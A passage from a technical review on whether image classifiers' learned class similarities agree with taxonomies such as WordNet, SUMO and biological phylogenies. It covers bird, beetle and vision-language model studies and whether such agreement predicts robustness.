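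|---|---|---|
| untrained VGG-16 | 0.02 / 0.22 | 0.03 / 0.22 |
| trained VGG-16 | 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.34 / 0.44 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.41 / 0.48 | 0.40 / 0.50 |
| hierarchy-aware ResNet-152 | 0.43 / 0.49 | 0.46 / 0.53 |

The published column labels may be swapped. A tree of random groups should score higher on the transitive version, where even "a dog is an entity" counts as correct, but the untrained network scores lower there.

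Either way, training made a large difference. The untrained score here is close to pure chance because Horta and colleagues represent a class by its output neuron, which has no connection with that class until training begins. The untrained baseline of Kim and colleagues, by contrast, reflected similarities between the pictures. Horta and colleagues needed the untrained score as a baseline because matching groups to WordNet produces some agreement for any tree.

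Hierarchy-aware training added between 0.01 and 0.06 to the scores of ResNet-152. Horta and colleagues found the gain statistically significant on ImageNet, but they treated different settings of the extraction method as repeated measurements. Their test therefore shows that the gain doesn't depend on one setting, but it doesn't show that the gain would recur if they trained the networks again.

They also computed the rank correlation between class similarities and WordNet. With Node2Vec, it was 0.44 for VGG-16 and 0.43 for ResNet-152, although ResNet-152 recovered noticeably more of the taxonomy's edges. A rank correlation can therefore miss a difference in how much of the taxonomy two models recover.

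### Linking only the closest classes

A tree without inner nodes avoids most of the problems of grouping and naming. In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) build one from a classifier's weights alone, without images. They compute the cosine similarity between every two proxies, then go through the pairs from most to least similar, linking each pair unless a chain of earlier links already connects it. For 100 classes, this produces 99 links, the same ones that single linkage would use for its merges. In some versions, they first divide the classes into clusters and build a separate tree for each.

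Each link's score is the depth in WordNet of the lowest common ancestor of its two classes, where "entity", at the top, has depth 1. The model's Similarity Depth is the average score over all links. It is high if the classes that are most similar in the network belong to the same specific category.

Filus and colleagues trained eight networks on Mini-ImageNet. Without clusters, the networks' Similarity Depth ranged from 7.08 to 7.64, compared with 8.52 to 8.56 when they built the links from WordNet's own similarities instead. With clusters, the ranges were 6.66 to 7.70 for the networks and 8.39 to 9.05 for WordNet.

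Filus and colleagues describe a depth of 7 to 8 as highly specific, but how specific it is depends on the branch. On the path from "entity" to "garbage truck", "wheeled vehicle" is at depth 8. On the path to "golden retriever", "animal" is at depth 7, "mammal" at 10 and "dog" at 14. Any two animals therefore share an ancestor at a depth of at least 7, so a network that linked each animal to another at random would reach that depth on those links. Filus and colleagues don't report the score of an untrained network, so it is hard to tell how much of the depth comes from finer distinctions.

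To test whether the links correspond to actual mistakes, they also built a second set of links in the same way, using the confusion matrix instead of the proxies. Similarity Graph Compliance is the share of links in one set that also occur in the other. It can be computed in either direction, giving the share of the network's strongest similarities that lead to frequent confusions or the share of frequent confusions that the similarities can explain. A looser version also counts two classes as linked if they are connected through other classes.

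In the plots for the eight networks, compliance increased with Similarity Depth. If this holds more generally, models that agree better with WordNet make errors that are easier to predict from their weights. That would support the claim that class distances explain a model's behaviour, though predictable errors needn't be rare or mild. The evidence is weak, because Filus and colleagues give no correlation coefficient and the eight depths differ little. With eight models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

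Individual links reveal more than the averages. In EfficientNetV2B0, one link connected "coral reef" with "rock beauty", a fish that lives on reefs. Their lowest common ancestor in WordNet is "object", at a depth of 3. To find out why they were linked, Filus and colleagues searched each class's training pictures for those closest to and furthest from the other class's proxy. The furthest were a reef photographed from a distance and a fish out of water. This suggests that the network placed the classes together because they usually appear in the same photographs. The link lowers the agreement with WordNet, which groups things by kind, but it reflects a real connection between the two classes.

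Other links looked more like defects. MaxViT, another of the eight networks, linked "robin" with "stage", possibly because the backgrounds are similar or because some musical instruments resemble branches. A single misplaced pair like this would barely change a correlation over 4,950 distances.

### Accuracy and agreement in vision-language models

Schwalbe and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. They extracted trees from 13 models on four datasets, representing each class by its pictures, by text, or by both, which gave 156 trees. They compared these with three general ontologies, SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago. An ontology arranges concepts by kind, much as WordNet does, although a concept can have several parents.

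Their main score, hierarchical consistency, examines each edge of the extracted tree. They replace the nodes at its two ends with the lowest common ancestors, in the ontology, of the classes below them. If the path from the upper concept to the lower one has δ steps, the edge scores

min(1, 2/δ),

or 0 if there is no such path. One or two steps give the full score, three give 0.67 and four give 0.5. The consistency of the tree is the average over all edges.

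This score is lenient. If the ontology is a tree, a path always exists, because the common ancestor of a set of classes can't lie below that of any of its subsets. Mixing unrelated classes therefore never produces a zero and lowers the score only by making some steps longer. The CUB results show that a high score can mean little. When Schwalbe and colleagues represented the 200 bird species by text, the models identified only 4.4 per cent of the pictures correctly, but their trees scored 0.98 against both SUMO and OpenCyc. General ontologies probably contain too little detail about bird species for any grouping to conflict with them.

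Across all 156 trees, consistency correlated negatively with zero-shot accuracy, measured by assigning each picture to the closest class vector without further training. The correlations were −0.46 for SUMO, −0.30 for Yago and −0.22 for OpenCyc. Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that there is a consistent trade-off between telling classes apart and arranging them plausibly.

However, the correlations combine different datasets. Models average 87 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, where their trees score about 0.81 against SUMO, and 49 per cent on CUB, where their trees score about 0.98. This difference would produce a negative correlation even if more accurate models had better trees within each dataset.

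The published averages for each model don't show the trade-off between accuracy and consistency. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the two is 0.47 for Yago, 0.36 for SUMO and 0.01 for OpenCyc. With so few models, none of these differs reliably from zero. The most accurate model, a version of SigLIP, also had the highest consistency with Yago and SUMO. Schwalbe and colleagues note that a model's accuracy is a weak indicator of how plausible its tree is.

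The comparison between pictures and text is more informative because it uses the same models and datasets for both. Trees from text were slightly more consistent, by 0.015 on average, but accuracy was far higher with pictures, at 74 per cent compared with 52. The advantage of text may come partly from the WordNet definitions included in the descriptions that Schwalbe and colleagues used. A definition usually names the broader category, so the descriptions already contained some of the taxonomy.

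Training on captions could also contribute. Nguyen and colleagues explain that it pulls the text embedding of "dog" towards the average of all pictures with that caption, whatever the breed. They prove that the text embeddings take on the hierarchy of the pictures in a simplified model where only the text embeddings can move. In this model, a category's percentage of violations in the text is at most its combined percentage of violations and near-violations in the pictures.

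Schwalbe and colleagues compare whole trees using a normalised tree edit distance. This is the smallest number of deletions, insertions and renamings that turn one tree into the other, divided by the number needed to delete the first tree and build the second from nothing. It is 0 for identical trees. Two random binary trees with the same 1,000 classes score about 0.54, and random trees with only a few classes score about 0.35.

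The picture and text trees of the same model were between 0.56 and 0.65 apart on average, so by this measure they were no more alike than random trees. One model can have two quite different trees with almost the same consistency. A claim that a vision-language model matches a taxonomy should therefore specify which encoder the tree came from.

### Moving the classes towards the taxonomy

Schwalbe and colleagues also tried to make trained models agree better with SUMO without retraining them. They selected the parts of SUMO closest to a model's own tree. They then calculated new positions for the embeddings of 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, aiming to make the distances between classes follow SUMO while preserving the relative positions of pictures within each class as far as possible. Finally, they trained a small network to move the embeddings of new pictures in the same way.

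The table gives the remaining distance to the SUMO tree as a percentage of the original distance, and the accuracy on 10,000 test pictures when each class is represented by the average of its pictures:

| Model | Remaining distance (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 79 | 80.3 | 68.2 |
| CLIP | 73 | 95.8 | 84.2 |
| FLAVA | 71 | 92.3 | 78.1 |
| SigLIP | 89 | 93.1 | 82.0 |

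CLIP's distance to the taxonomy fell by about a quarter, but its error rate rose from 4.2 to 15.8 per cent. Schwalbe and colleagues call the loss of accuracy moderate, although CLIP made nearly four times as many mistakes. When they represented the classes by text, accuracy fell further, by 17 to 22 percentage points. All four models came closer to the taxonomy and became worse at recognising pictures, though a different method might reduce accuracy less.

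## Species classifiers compared with biological classification

WordNet and SUMO arrange things by how people talk and think about them, so a model that departs from either isn't necessarily wrong about the world. Living species are a better test case because they have an actual family tree, and biologists can work out much of it from DNA without using photographs.

### Ranks and dated trees

Biology supplies two kinds of reference. The older kind is a ranked taxonomy, which sorts every species into a genus, a family, an order, a class, a phylum and a kingdom. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) describes the wildlife photo collection iNat21 as having 10,000 species in 4,884 genera, 1,103 families, 273 orders, 51 classes, 13 phyla and 3 kingdoms. All species are equally deep in such a tree, so the distance between two species depends only on the lowest rank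 they share: 2 steps for a genus, 4 for a family, 6 for an order and 8 for a class.

The other kind is a phylogeny, a tree of descent whose branches show the order in which lineages separated. In a dated phylogeny, each branch also has a length in millions of years. The distance between two living species is then twice the time since their last common ancestor.

A phylogeny contains information that ranks leave out. Birds form a single class, so species from any two bird orders are 8 steps apart, and a penguin is as far from an albatross as from an ostrich. In the phylogeny, the penguin is much closer to the albatross. Ranks don't correspond to fixed ages either. Biologists put humans and chimpanzees in different genera, but the fruit fly genus *Drosophila* is several times older than the split between them.

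In a small dataset, some taxonomic ranks provide little information about whether a classifier's distances match the taxonomy. Shi (2026), in *What Drives Hierarchy-Aware Image Retrieval?*, matched the 200 bird classes of CUB to a checklist of bird species and found 124 genera, 87 of which contained only one class. Those 87 classes have no other member of their genus in the dataset, so the genus level can't show whether the model places them near their close relatives.

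### Why distant relatives look alike

An image classifier can use only a species' appearance, which doesn't always reflect its ancestry. In convergent evolution, natural selection produces similar bodies in distantly related lineages that live in similar ways. Whales and sharks both have streamlined bodies, fins and powerful tails, but whales are mammals and are more closely related to humans than to sharks.

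WordNet follows biology in placing whales closer to humans than to sharks. *Combinaison d'information visuelle, conceptuelle, et contextuelle pour la construction automatique de hierarchies* (2013) gives the WordNet distances as 7 from whale to human and 11 from whale to shark, and argues that such distances are a poor guide to the content of pictures. A network that placed whales close to sharks would score worse against WordNet, even though the two animals look alike.

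### A classifier for 10,922 kinds of bird

Sun (2026), in *Quantifying Avian Morphological Evolution through Deep Representation Learning*, trained a 34-layer ResNet on photographs of 10,922 bird species. The labels contained no information about which species are related. The network classified 87.6 per cent of the validation photographs correctly. Sun then compared the species by the angles between their proxies.

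The average angle between two species was 90 degrees, as expected for unrelated directions, so most species were about equally far from each other, much as in neural collapse. Species in the same family or order were closer, typically around 69 degrees apart.

Sun also clustered the proxies and looked for branches in which more than 85 per cent of the species belonged to one family or one order. There were 391 such branches for families and 94 for orders. Birds have only about 250 families and just over 40 orders, so the extracted tree must have split many of these groups across several branches.

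To compare the proxies with a dated phylogeny, Sun used K-mult, a statistic from evolutionary biology. Its benchmark is Brownian motion, a model in which traits drift at random, so that the expected squared distance between two species is proportional to the time since they separated. The statistic is

K-mult = observed (MSE₀ / MSE) ÷ expected (MSE₀ / MSE),

where MSE₀ measures how widely the species scatter around their average, and MSE measures the same thing after allowing for shared ancestry. The expected ratio is the one under Brownian motion. A value of 1 means that the species resemble their relatives as much as this model predicts. Below 1 they resemble them less, and above 1 they resemble them more. The exact placement of Layer and Rhodes, applied to a dated tree, would score exactly 1.

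A model that ignores ancestry doesn't score 0, however. Suppose four species form two pairs. The two pairs separated 100 million years ago, and the species within each pair separated 20 million years ago. Three possible arrangements give:

| Arrangement | K-mult |
|---|---|
| squared distances proportional to time since separation | 1 |
| all four species equally far apart | 0.39 |
| the two species of each pair at the same point | 2.45 |

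A fully collapsed classifier would therefore score 0.39 on this tree, and shuffling the names of the species would change nothing.

Sun found a K-mult of 0.415 for the 198 species in a published dated phylogeny. The highest value in 999 shuffles of the species names was 0.363, so the p-value is 0.001, the lowest this test can give. The proxies therefore contain some information about ancestry, but the match is weak, because 0.415 is about 8 per cent of the way from the highest shuffled value to 1.

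### Which traits followed ancestry

Sun next rotated the proxies into new coordinates, ordered by how closely they follow the phylogeny, and compared these with a database of bird traits. The table shows how much of the variation in some of the traits the best single coordinate explained:

| Trait | Variation explained (%) | Best coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| main lifestyle, such as aerial or ground-dwelling | 32 | 1 |
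| wing length | 32 | 1 |
| feeding niche | 27 | 1 |
| habitat | 25 | 1 |
| lower leg length | 24 | 1 |
| beak depth | 14 | 9 |
| level in the food chain | 6 | 10 |
| body mass | 6 | 1 |

Eleven of the sixteen traits were most strongly related to the first coordinate, which follows ancestry most closely. This doesn't prove that the network uses those traits. Closely related species tend to have similar wing lengths, for example, so wing length would correlate to some extent with any coordinate that follows ancestry. The low figure for body mass may be due to the lack of scale in photographs, but that can't fully explain it, because wing length also depends on size.

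The first coordinate alone had a K value of 2.08. Sun concludes that the network has separated inherited features from convergent ones. The evidence is weak because the method chooses the first coordinate for following ancestry. Even with shuffled names, its K value reached 1.33.

The convergent features are easier to see in the extracted tree. Tinamous, which are related to ostriches and emus, were deep among the landfowl, the order of chickens and quails. Both groups have compact bodies and live on the ground. Buttonquails and lyrebirds were also among the landfowl. Swallows were next to swifts, which also catch insects in flight, although swallows are songbirds and swifts are closer to hummingbirds. Owls were grouped with hawks and falcons, which also have hooked beaks and forward-facing eyes.

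Penguins were close to auks and to the order of albatrosses and petrels. Sun infers from this that the network relies on body shape, because penguin feathers look more like scales than ordinary plumage. Colour could also have contributed, as many of these birds are dark above and white below. Penguins are closely related to albatrosses and petrels, so only their similarity to auks, which are relatives of gulls, is a case of convergent evolution.

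### Does learning species weaken the match?

*Phylogenetic signal in marine mammal and bird vocalizations* (2026) made a similar comparison with animal calls, using three general audio models trained without animal sounds. For marine mammals, phylogenetic distance accounted for roughly 15 to 30 per cent of the variation in the distances between calls. A standard hand-designed description of the sounds showed no significant link.

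For birds, BirdNET, a classifier for 6,000 bird species, did no better than the general models, and its estimate was lower. One possible reason is that learning to distinguish close relatives pushes them apart, as the theory of neural collapse would suggest. But BirdNET differs from the other models in more than its training task. *Phylogenetic signal in marine mammal and bird vocalizations* proposes a cleaner experiment in which one audio model is measured before and after training it to classify species. If the task is responsible, the link with ancestry should weaken after training.

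### Building beetle trees from photographs

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Morphology-Aware Multimodal Representation Learning for Insect Phylogenetic Reconstruction*, went further and tried to reconstruct a phylogeny from image embeddings. They used photographs of pinned rove beetles from 44 genera and averaged the embeddings of each genus. They then treated the 768 numbers in each average as bodily traits that had evolved by Brownian motion, and used standard phylogenetic software rather than clustering to find a well-supported tree.

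They scored each tree by its Robinson-Foulds distance from the reference phylogeny. This distance is the number of splits, or divisions of the genera into two sets, that occur in only one of the two trees. A tree of *n* genera with two branches at every node has *n* − 3 splits, so two such trees can differ by at most 2*n* − 6, which is 82 for 44 genera. Dividing the distance by this maximum gives a score from 0 for identical trees to 1 for trees with no split in common.

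Liu and colleagues also give the number of shared splits as a share of 41, the most that a tree of 44 genera can have. Their two sets of figures fit together only if the reference phylogeny has 34 splits, presumably because it leaves some relationships open. This makes the results easier to read:

| Network | Normalised distance | Splits recovered, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| BEiT v2 | 0.91 | 0 |
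| BioCLIP | 0.87 | 2 |
| DINOv2 | 0.72 | 8 |
| DINOv2, trained further on the beetle pictures | 0.70 | 9 |
| DINOv2, trained further on pictures and descriptions | 0.65 | 11 |

Two unrelated trees of this size would usually share no split, or one at most. DINOv2 learned from pictures without labels, so the eight splits its tree shares with the known one are good evidence that the beetles' appearance reflects their ancestry to some degree. Learning to tell the genera apart didn't weaken the match, contrary to what the bird calls might suggest, though one more shared split is too small a gain to show that the match improved.

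The best network was also trained on written descriptions of each genus, which GPT-5.2 drafted and specialists checked. These added expert information that isn't in the photographs, but the network still missed 23 of the 34 splits. The Robinson-Foulds distance is a harsh measure, because one misplaced genus can remove every split between its position and the correct one. Many of the genera could therefore still be near their relatives.

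### BioCLIP 2 and circular agreement

BioCLIP recovered only two splits, although it had learned from the names of biological groups. Its successor shows more clearly what such names contribute. Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *BIOCLIP 2*, trained a model on 214 million pictures from 952,257 biological groups, most of them species. Like CLIP, the model learns to match pictures with text, but much of the text consists of taxonomic names. For a lion, a tiger and a daisy, the names are:

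- Animalia Chordata Mammalia Carnivora Felidae *Panthera leo*
- Animalia Chordata Mammalia Carnivora Felidae *Panthera tigris*
- Plantae Tracheophyta Magnoliopsida Asterales Asteraceae *Bellis perennis*

The taxonomic names of the lion and the tiger differ only in the last word, so the text encoder is likely to give them similar embeddings. Training then pulls the pictures of each species towards the embedding of its name. If the lion ends up near the tiger and far from the daisy, this is partly because the embeddings of their names were already arranged that way. Gu and colleagues credit the taxonomic labels with bringing related species together.

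Agreement with a ranked taxonomy is therefore weak evidence of what such a model has discovered on its own, though it does show that the model can apply the taxonomy to new pictures. The layout also reflects features that aren't in the names. Darwin's finches lie roughly in order of beak size, and freshwater fish separate from other fish more clearly as the training data grow. But related species often have similar beaks and habitats, so the names may have contributed to these patterns too. The evidence also comes largely from two-dimensional plots, which can distort the distances between groups.

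Gu and colleagues trained another version on a smaller dataset with scientific names alone, and its accuracy at predicting the habitats of fish fell by 1.3 per cent. Using scientific names alone doesn't remove the circularity, because each name begins with the genus. Plain class labels would remove it, but the version trained with them was less accurate on all the tasks. These comparisons measure only accuracy, so they don't show how much of the arrangement of species comes from the names.

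A fairer test would use relationships that the names don't encode. All the rove beetles in the study by Liu and colleagues belong to one family, so their taxonomic names are identical down to that level and contain no information about which genera are closest. BioCLIP did little better than chance on these relationships, while DINOv2, which was trained without names, did much better.

### When the reference is the wrong standard

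A taxonomy can be correct and still be a poor guide to how things look. Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, measured the difference on CIFAR-100. They combined five measures of similarity in WordNet into one score, and five measures of visual similarity into another. Four of the visual measures compared the pictures directly, for instance pixel by pixel, and the fifth was how often trained networks confused two classes. The rank correlations with similarity in WordNet were:

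| Compared with WordNet similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|
| all five visual measures combined | 0.23 |
| confusions alone | 0.39 |

Both figures include the similarity of each class to itself, which is bound to be high. Leaving out these pairs would lower the correlations only slightly, to about 0.21 and 0.37. Learned similarity and taxonomic similarity are related, but only loosely. Orchids and sunflowers, for example, are both flowers but look quite different. The three strongest disagreements all paired "forest" with an animal that people usually photograph among trees.

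The correlation of 0.23 is low partly because the visual measures hardly agreed with each other, with an average correlation of 0.17 compared with 0.89 for the five measures based on WordNet. The higher figure for confusions suggests that trained networks respond to features closer to the taxonomy than raw pixels are.

Everyday ideas of similarity can differ from both appearance and ancestry. Barz and Denzler (2020), in *Content-based Image Retrieval and the Semantic Gap in the Deep Learning Era*, point out that people consider humans and apes much less alike in meaning than a caterpillar and a butterfly, although humans and apes look more alike. Biological classification also places the caterpillar close to the butterfly, and the two may even be the same species, but it counts humans as apes. The CIFAR-100 tree places women 4 steps from both chimpanzees and tigers, and the caterpillar as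 close to the cockroach as to the butterfly. A model whose class distances differ from the tree's on both points could be closer to biological classification.

Some of WordNet's defects are unrelated to similarity. Its depth is uneven, partly because its makers divided animals so finely. If "entity" is level 1, "coral reef" is at level 8 and "golden retriever" is at level 18. Park, Wang and Yu (2025), in *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition*, found that ImageNet classes range from 5 to 19 levels deep and that 30 per cent have more than one valid path to the top. *SELECT* (2024) puts the range at 6 to 15 levels, perhaps because it counts along different paths. *BREEDS* (2020) traces the problem to WordNet's purpose, which is to arrange the meanings of words rather than objects.

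Biological trees can be uneven for practical reasons as well. In *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (2026), the tree goes down to the family for wasps, but only to the order for grasshoppers and crickets, which were rarer in the data or harder to tell apart. The number of steps between two insects in this tree depends partly on how many labelled pictures were available.

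Cleaning up a taxonomy can introduce new mistakes. Park and colleagues reduced ImageNet to a three-level tree of 505 classes, with help from ChatGPT and a manual review. The tree still lists "boathouse" as a religious building, along with churches and mosques, and "radio telescope" as a kind of magnifier. A model that grouped either class more sensibly would get a lower score.

Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Gold Standard, No Problem* that several taxonomies can be valid for the same concepts. For example, a botanist would group the tomato with fruits and a cook would group it with vegetables, and neither would be wrong. For species, descent settles most such disputes, but only if the user cares about descent. Someone who wants to know which mushrooms people are likely to mix up needs a tree based on appearance.

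### Reading a mismatch

Since there may be no agreed standard, Wullschleger and colleagues use the comparison to test the taxonomy. They embed a written description of each concept and correlate the similarities between embeddings with those in the taxonomy. The correlation fell when they deliberately moved branches to the wrong places. They treat a low correlation as evidence against the taxonomy, whereas Kim and colleagues would treat it as evidence against the model. Researchers can't tell from the score alone whether the taxonomy or the model is wrong, because it is the same kind of number in both cases. They also need to examine the individual mismatches and other evidence.

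Some mismatches come from poor data or poor learning. In the bird classifier, many extinct species formed a cluster of their own, probably because their pictures showed skeletons or paintings. Some recently recognised species also clustered together, perhaps because the network had seen too few pictures of them. Sun removed 249 species from the later analyses for these reasons. If retraining with more or better pictures removes a mismatch, the taxonomy did not cause it.

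The tinamou's placement among the landfowl is different, because independent evidence supports the resemblance. Zoologists had described it long before the model was trained, and it fits how the birds live. It would also be a sign of a real resemblance if networks of different designs, or people who don't know the taxonomy, made the same grouping. When the resemblance is real, the model's distances correctly match the birds' appearance, and moving the tinamou towards the ostrich could make the model worse at recognising either bird.

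A fault in the reference tree should show up when researchers compare it with a second taxonomy made for another purpose. For species, they can also check the DNA. Liu and colleagues checked it for two beetle genera, *Gabronthus* and *Heterothops*, which their best photograph-based tree placed close together and the reference phylogeny kept apart. A tree based on a single mitochondrial gene also placed them close together. However, the gene sequences as a whole were not especially similar, and the gene tree's grouping may result from two changes that occurred separately in both lineages. Liu and colleagues left the reference phylogeny unchanged and treated the match between photographs and gene as a lead for further study.

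## Whether agreement predicts errors and robustness across models

Examining mismatches one at a time, as with the beetles, takes expert knowledge. The comparison would be far more useful if a single score could predict a model's reliability beyond what test accuracy predicts.

There is little direct evidence that agreement with a taxonomy predicts a model's errors or robustness. Kim and colleagues found only a weak link between agreement and accuracy, and Schwalbe and colleagues found a negative one across 156 trees. Filus and colleagues saw an upward trend between Similarity Depth and compliance, but in only eight networks. Larger studies measure something slightly different: the severity of a model's mistakes, its agreement with human judgements, or the shape of its embeddings.

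### Mistake severity as a predictor

In *LCA-on-the-Line*, the source of the information distance described earlier, Shi and colleagues tested 75 ready-made models. Of these, 36 were vision models that had learned ImageNet's class labels, and 39 were vision-language models such as CLIP. For each model, they took the ordinary ImageNet test pictures that it got wrong and averaged the information distance between the predicted class and the correct one. They then checked how well this average predicted out-of-distribution accuracy, using five other collections of pictures:

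- ImageNet-v2, a repeat of the original collection by similar methods
- ImageNet-Sketch, black-and-white sketches
- ImageNet-R, renditions such as paintings, toys and statues
- ImageNet-A, photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong
- ObjectNet, photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings

The reasoning behind the prediction is that a network can recognise an ostrich by its long legs and neck, or by the grass it usually stands on. A network that relies on legs and neck tends to mistake an ostrich for a crane or a flamingo, while one that relies on grass may mistake it for a lion. A painting or a toy keeps the legs and neck but often leaves out the grass. Mild mistakes on ordinary photographs could therefore be a sign that the network uses features that still work on other kinds of images.

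The table shows how strongly ordinary accuracy and mistake distance correlate with accuracy on each collection, ignoring the sign:

| Collection | All 75: accuracy | All 75: mistake distance | Vision: accuracy | Vision: mistake distance | Vision-language: accuracy | Vision-language: mistake distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
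| ImageNet-R | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| ObjectNet | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Across all 75 models, mistake distance is a much better predictor than accuracy on every collection except ImageNet-v2, whose pictures look much like the originals. But the advantage disappears within either family, where accuracy has the higher correlation in six of the ten comparisons and most of the differences are tiny.

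The strong result across all 75 models therefore comes from the difference between the two families. Vision-language models do much better on unusual pictures than their ImageNet accuracy suggests. Shi and colleagues think this is partly because the vision models were trained on ImageNet itself, which inflates their accuracy there. Vision-language models also learn from more varied pictures, and from captions that contain part of the hierarchy. The varied pictures could make them more robust while the captions make their mistakes milder, without either effect causing the other. A much simpler predictor that combines accuracy with whether the model learned from captions might work just as well.

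### Averaging over mistakes only

The differences in mistake distance are small. ResNet-50 gets 73.3 per cent of the ImageNet pictures right, and its mistakes have an average distance of 6.54. A CLIP model with a similar image network gets only 57.9 per cent right, with an average distance of 6.33. These distances correspond to the true and predicted classes sharing a category of about 93 classes for ResNet-50 and 80 for CLIP. Yet the CLIP model is much more accurate on ImageNet-R, where it gets 56.2 per cent right and ResNet-50 gets 36.1 per cent.

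Because the average leaves out correct answers, a model can lower it by making additional mild mistakes. Suppose a model makes 10 mistakes at distance 3 and 10 at distance 9, an average of 6. If it made 20 more mistakes at distance 3, the average would fall to 4.5, even though the model would have made twice as many mistakes and corrected none. Counting correct answers as zero reverses the order of ResNet-50 and the CLIP model, which then average 1.75 and 2.66 per picture. Shi and colleagues mention the extreme case of a model that always names the class nearest to the right one, which would make the mildest possible mistakes but have zero accuracy.

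They also illustrate their hypothesis with a simulation of four classes in two related pairs, using two features. One feature follows the pairs, and the other separates the four classes better but puts unrelated classes close together. On ordinary data, a model that used the first feature had an error rate of 33 per cent, and a model that used the second had 14 per cent. When the second feature was missing from the data, the first model's error rate was 32 per cent and the second's was 75 per cent. Choosing between the models in advance by mistake distance would have picked the more robust one, while choosing by accuracy would have picked the other.

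This shows that the mechanism is possible, but the outcome depends on Shi and colleagues' initial choice to make the surviving feature the one that follows the hierarchy. If the other feature had survived, the wrong model would have scored better on mistake distance. Tests on real models are needed to find out which kind of feature usually survives.

### Whether the tree has to be WordNet

Shi and colleagues also replaced WordNet with hierarchies taken from the models. For each of the 75 models, they computed the prototypes of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and divided them into 2 clusters, then separately into 4, 8 and so on up to 512. The distance between two classes depended on the finest division that still kept them together. They used each hierarchy to measure the mistakes of all 75 models.

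| Correlation with accuracy on | WordNet | Average of 75 hierarchies | Best of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| ObjectNet | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

On the four collections that differ most from ImageNet, even the best of the 75 hierarchies did worse than WordNet, so WordNet seems to contribute something that the models' own groupings lack. But the worst hierarchy still predicted accuracy on these collections much better than ordinary accuracy did, even though some of the 75 came from weak early networks such as AlexNet. Any sensible grouping of classes by similarity seems to provide much of the predictive power, even if it contains some zoological errors.

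### From class distances to mistakes

*LCA-on-the-Line* measures which wrong answers a model gives, whereas the taxonomy test measures distances between class representatives. In an idealised classifier, the distances determine the mistakes. Suppose that all proxies have length one, and that the embeddings of dog pictures scatter around the dog proxy equally in every direction, with standard deviation σ. If another class's proxy is at a straight-line distance *d* from the dog proxy, the probability that it scores higher than "dog" is

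Φ(−*d*/2σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution below *z*. With σ = 0.25 and a cat proxy 60 degrees away, *d* is 1 and the probability is 2.3 per cent. For a rose proxy 90 degrees away, *d* is 1.41 and the probability is 0.23 per cent. The dog is ten times as likely to lose to the cat as to the rose.

A model can pass the taxonomy test and still make severe mistakes, because real embeddings scatter more in some directions than in others. If dog pictures differ mainly in how much garden they show, their embeddings may scatter twice as widely towards the rose as towards the cat. The probability for the rose then rises to 7.9 per cent, higher than for the cat, although neither proxy has moved.

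Researchers would have to take both measures from the same models to see whether models whose class distances agree better with the taxonomy also make milder mistakes.

Shi and colleagues found some indirect evidence for a connection. They used each of the 75 hierarchies to train a new final layer for ResNet-18, giving partial credit to classes close to the right one. Hierarchies from models with milder mistakes tended to produce layers with higher out-of-distribution accuracy. The correlations were between 0.54 and 0.74 on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and 0.24 on ObjectNet. Because the hierarchies come from the models' prototypes, this suggests that models with milder mistakes also arrange their classes more usefully. But the vision-language models again tended to do better, so this link may also largely reflect the difference between the two model families.

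### Agreement with human judgements

Human similarity judgements can replace the taxonomy. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) compared 491 image models with more than 425,000 judgements from about 1,200 people. One of its measures applies the triplet test to individual pictures, using people's answers instead of those derived from the tree.

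They expected a U-shaped relation between agreement and the ability to learn a new class from a few examples. Their argument treats learning as a conversation in which a teacher describes a new object only by answering triplet questions. If the learner disagrees with the teacher on a share ε of all triplets, each answer carries at most

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. With no disagreement, this is 1 bit. With 10 per cent disagreement it is 0.53, so the learner needs about 1.9 times as many answers, and with 40 per cent it needs about 34 times as many. At 50 per cent the answers are useless. Beyond that point they become useful again, because a learner who knows that most answers are wrong can reverse them all.

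The models did show a U-shape. The table gives the average accuracy of the five models with the highest triplet agreement, the five closest to the average and the five with the lowest:

| Collection | Highest agreement (%) | Average agreement (%) | Lowest agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 44.6 | 18.4 | 30.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 54.3 | 41.8 | 50.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.3 | 29.9 | 37.0 |

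Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high agreement with people is often sufficient for robustness but not necessary. A model that scores below average on a test of agreement isn't necessarily fragile, and raising a low score to a middling one could make a model worse.

However, the theory may not explain the U-shape. It puts the lowest point at 50 per cent agreement, whereas Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured from the average of their 491 models, which needn't be 50 per cent. The left side of the U may also come largely from one model design, BEiT. All the BEiT models, which learn partly by filling in hidden parts of pictures, had very low agreement and learned well from few examples.

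The link is also much weaker across all 491 models than it appears from the groups of five. Sucholutsky and Griffiths correlated accuracy on the three collections with the squared difference between a model's agreement and the average. After controlling for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, they found correlations between 0.15 and 0.24, so agreement explained at most 6 per cent of the remaining variation. It explained about 20 per cent of the variation in learning from a single example per class on CIFAR-100, but less for pictures of clothing and less still for handwritten digits.

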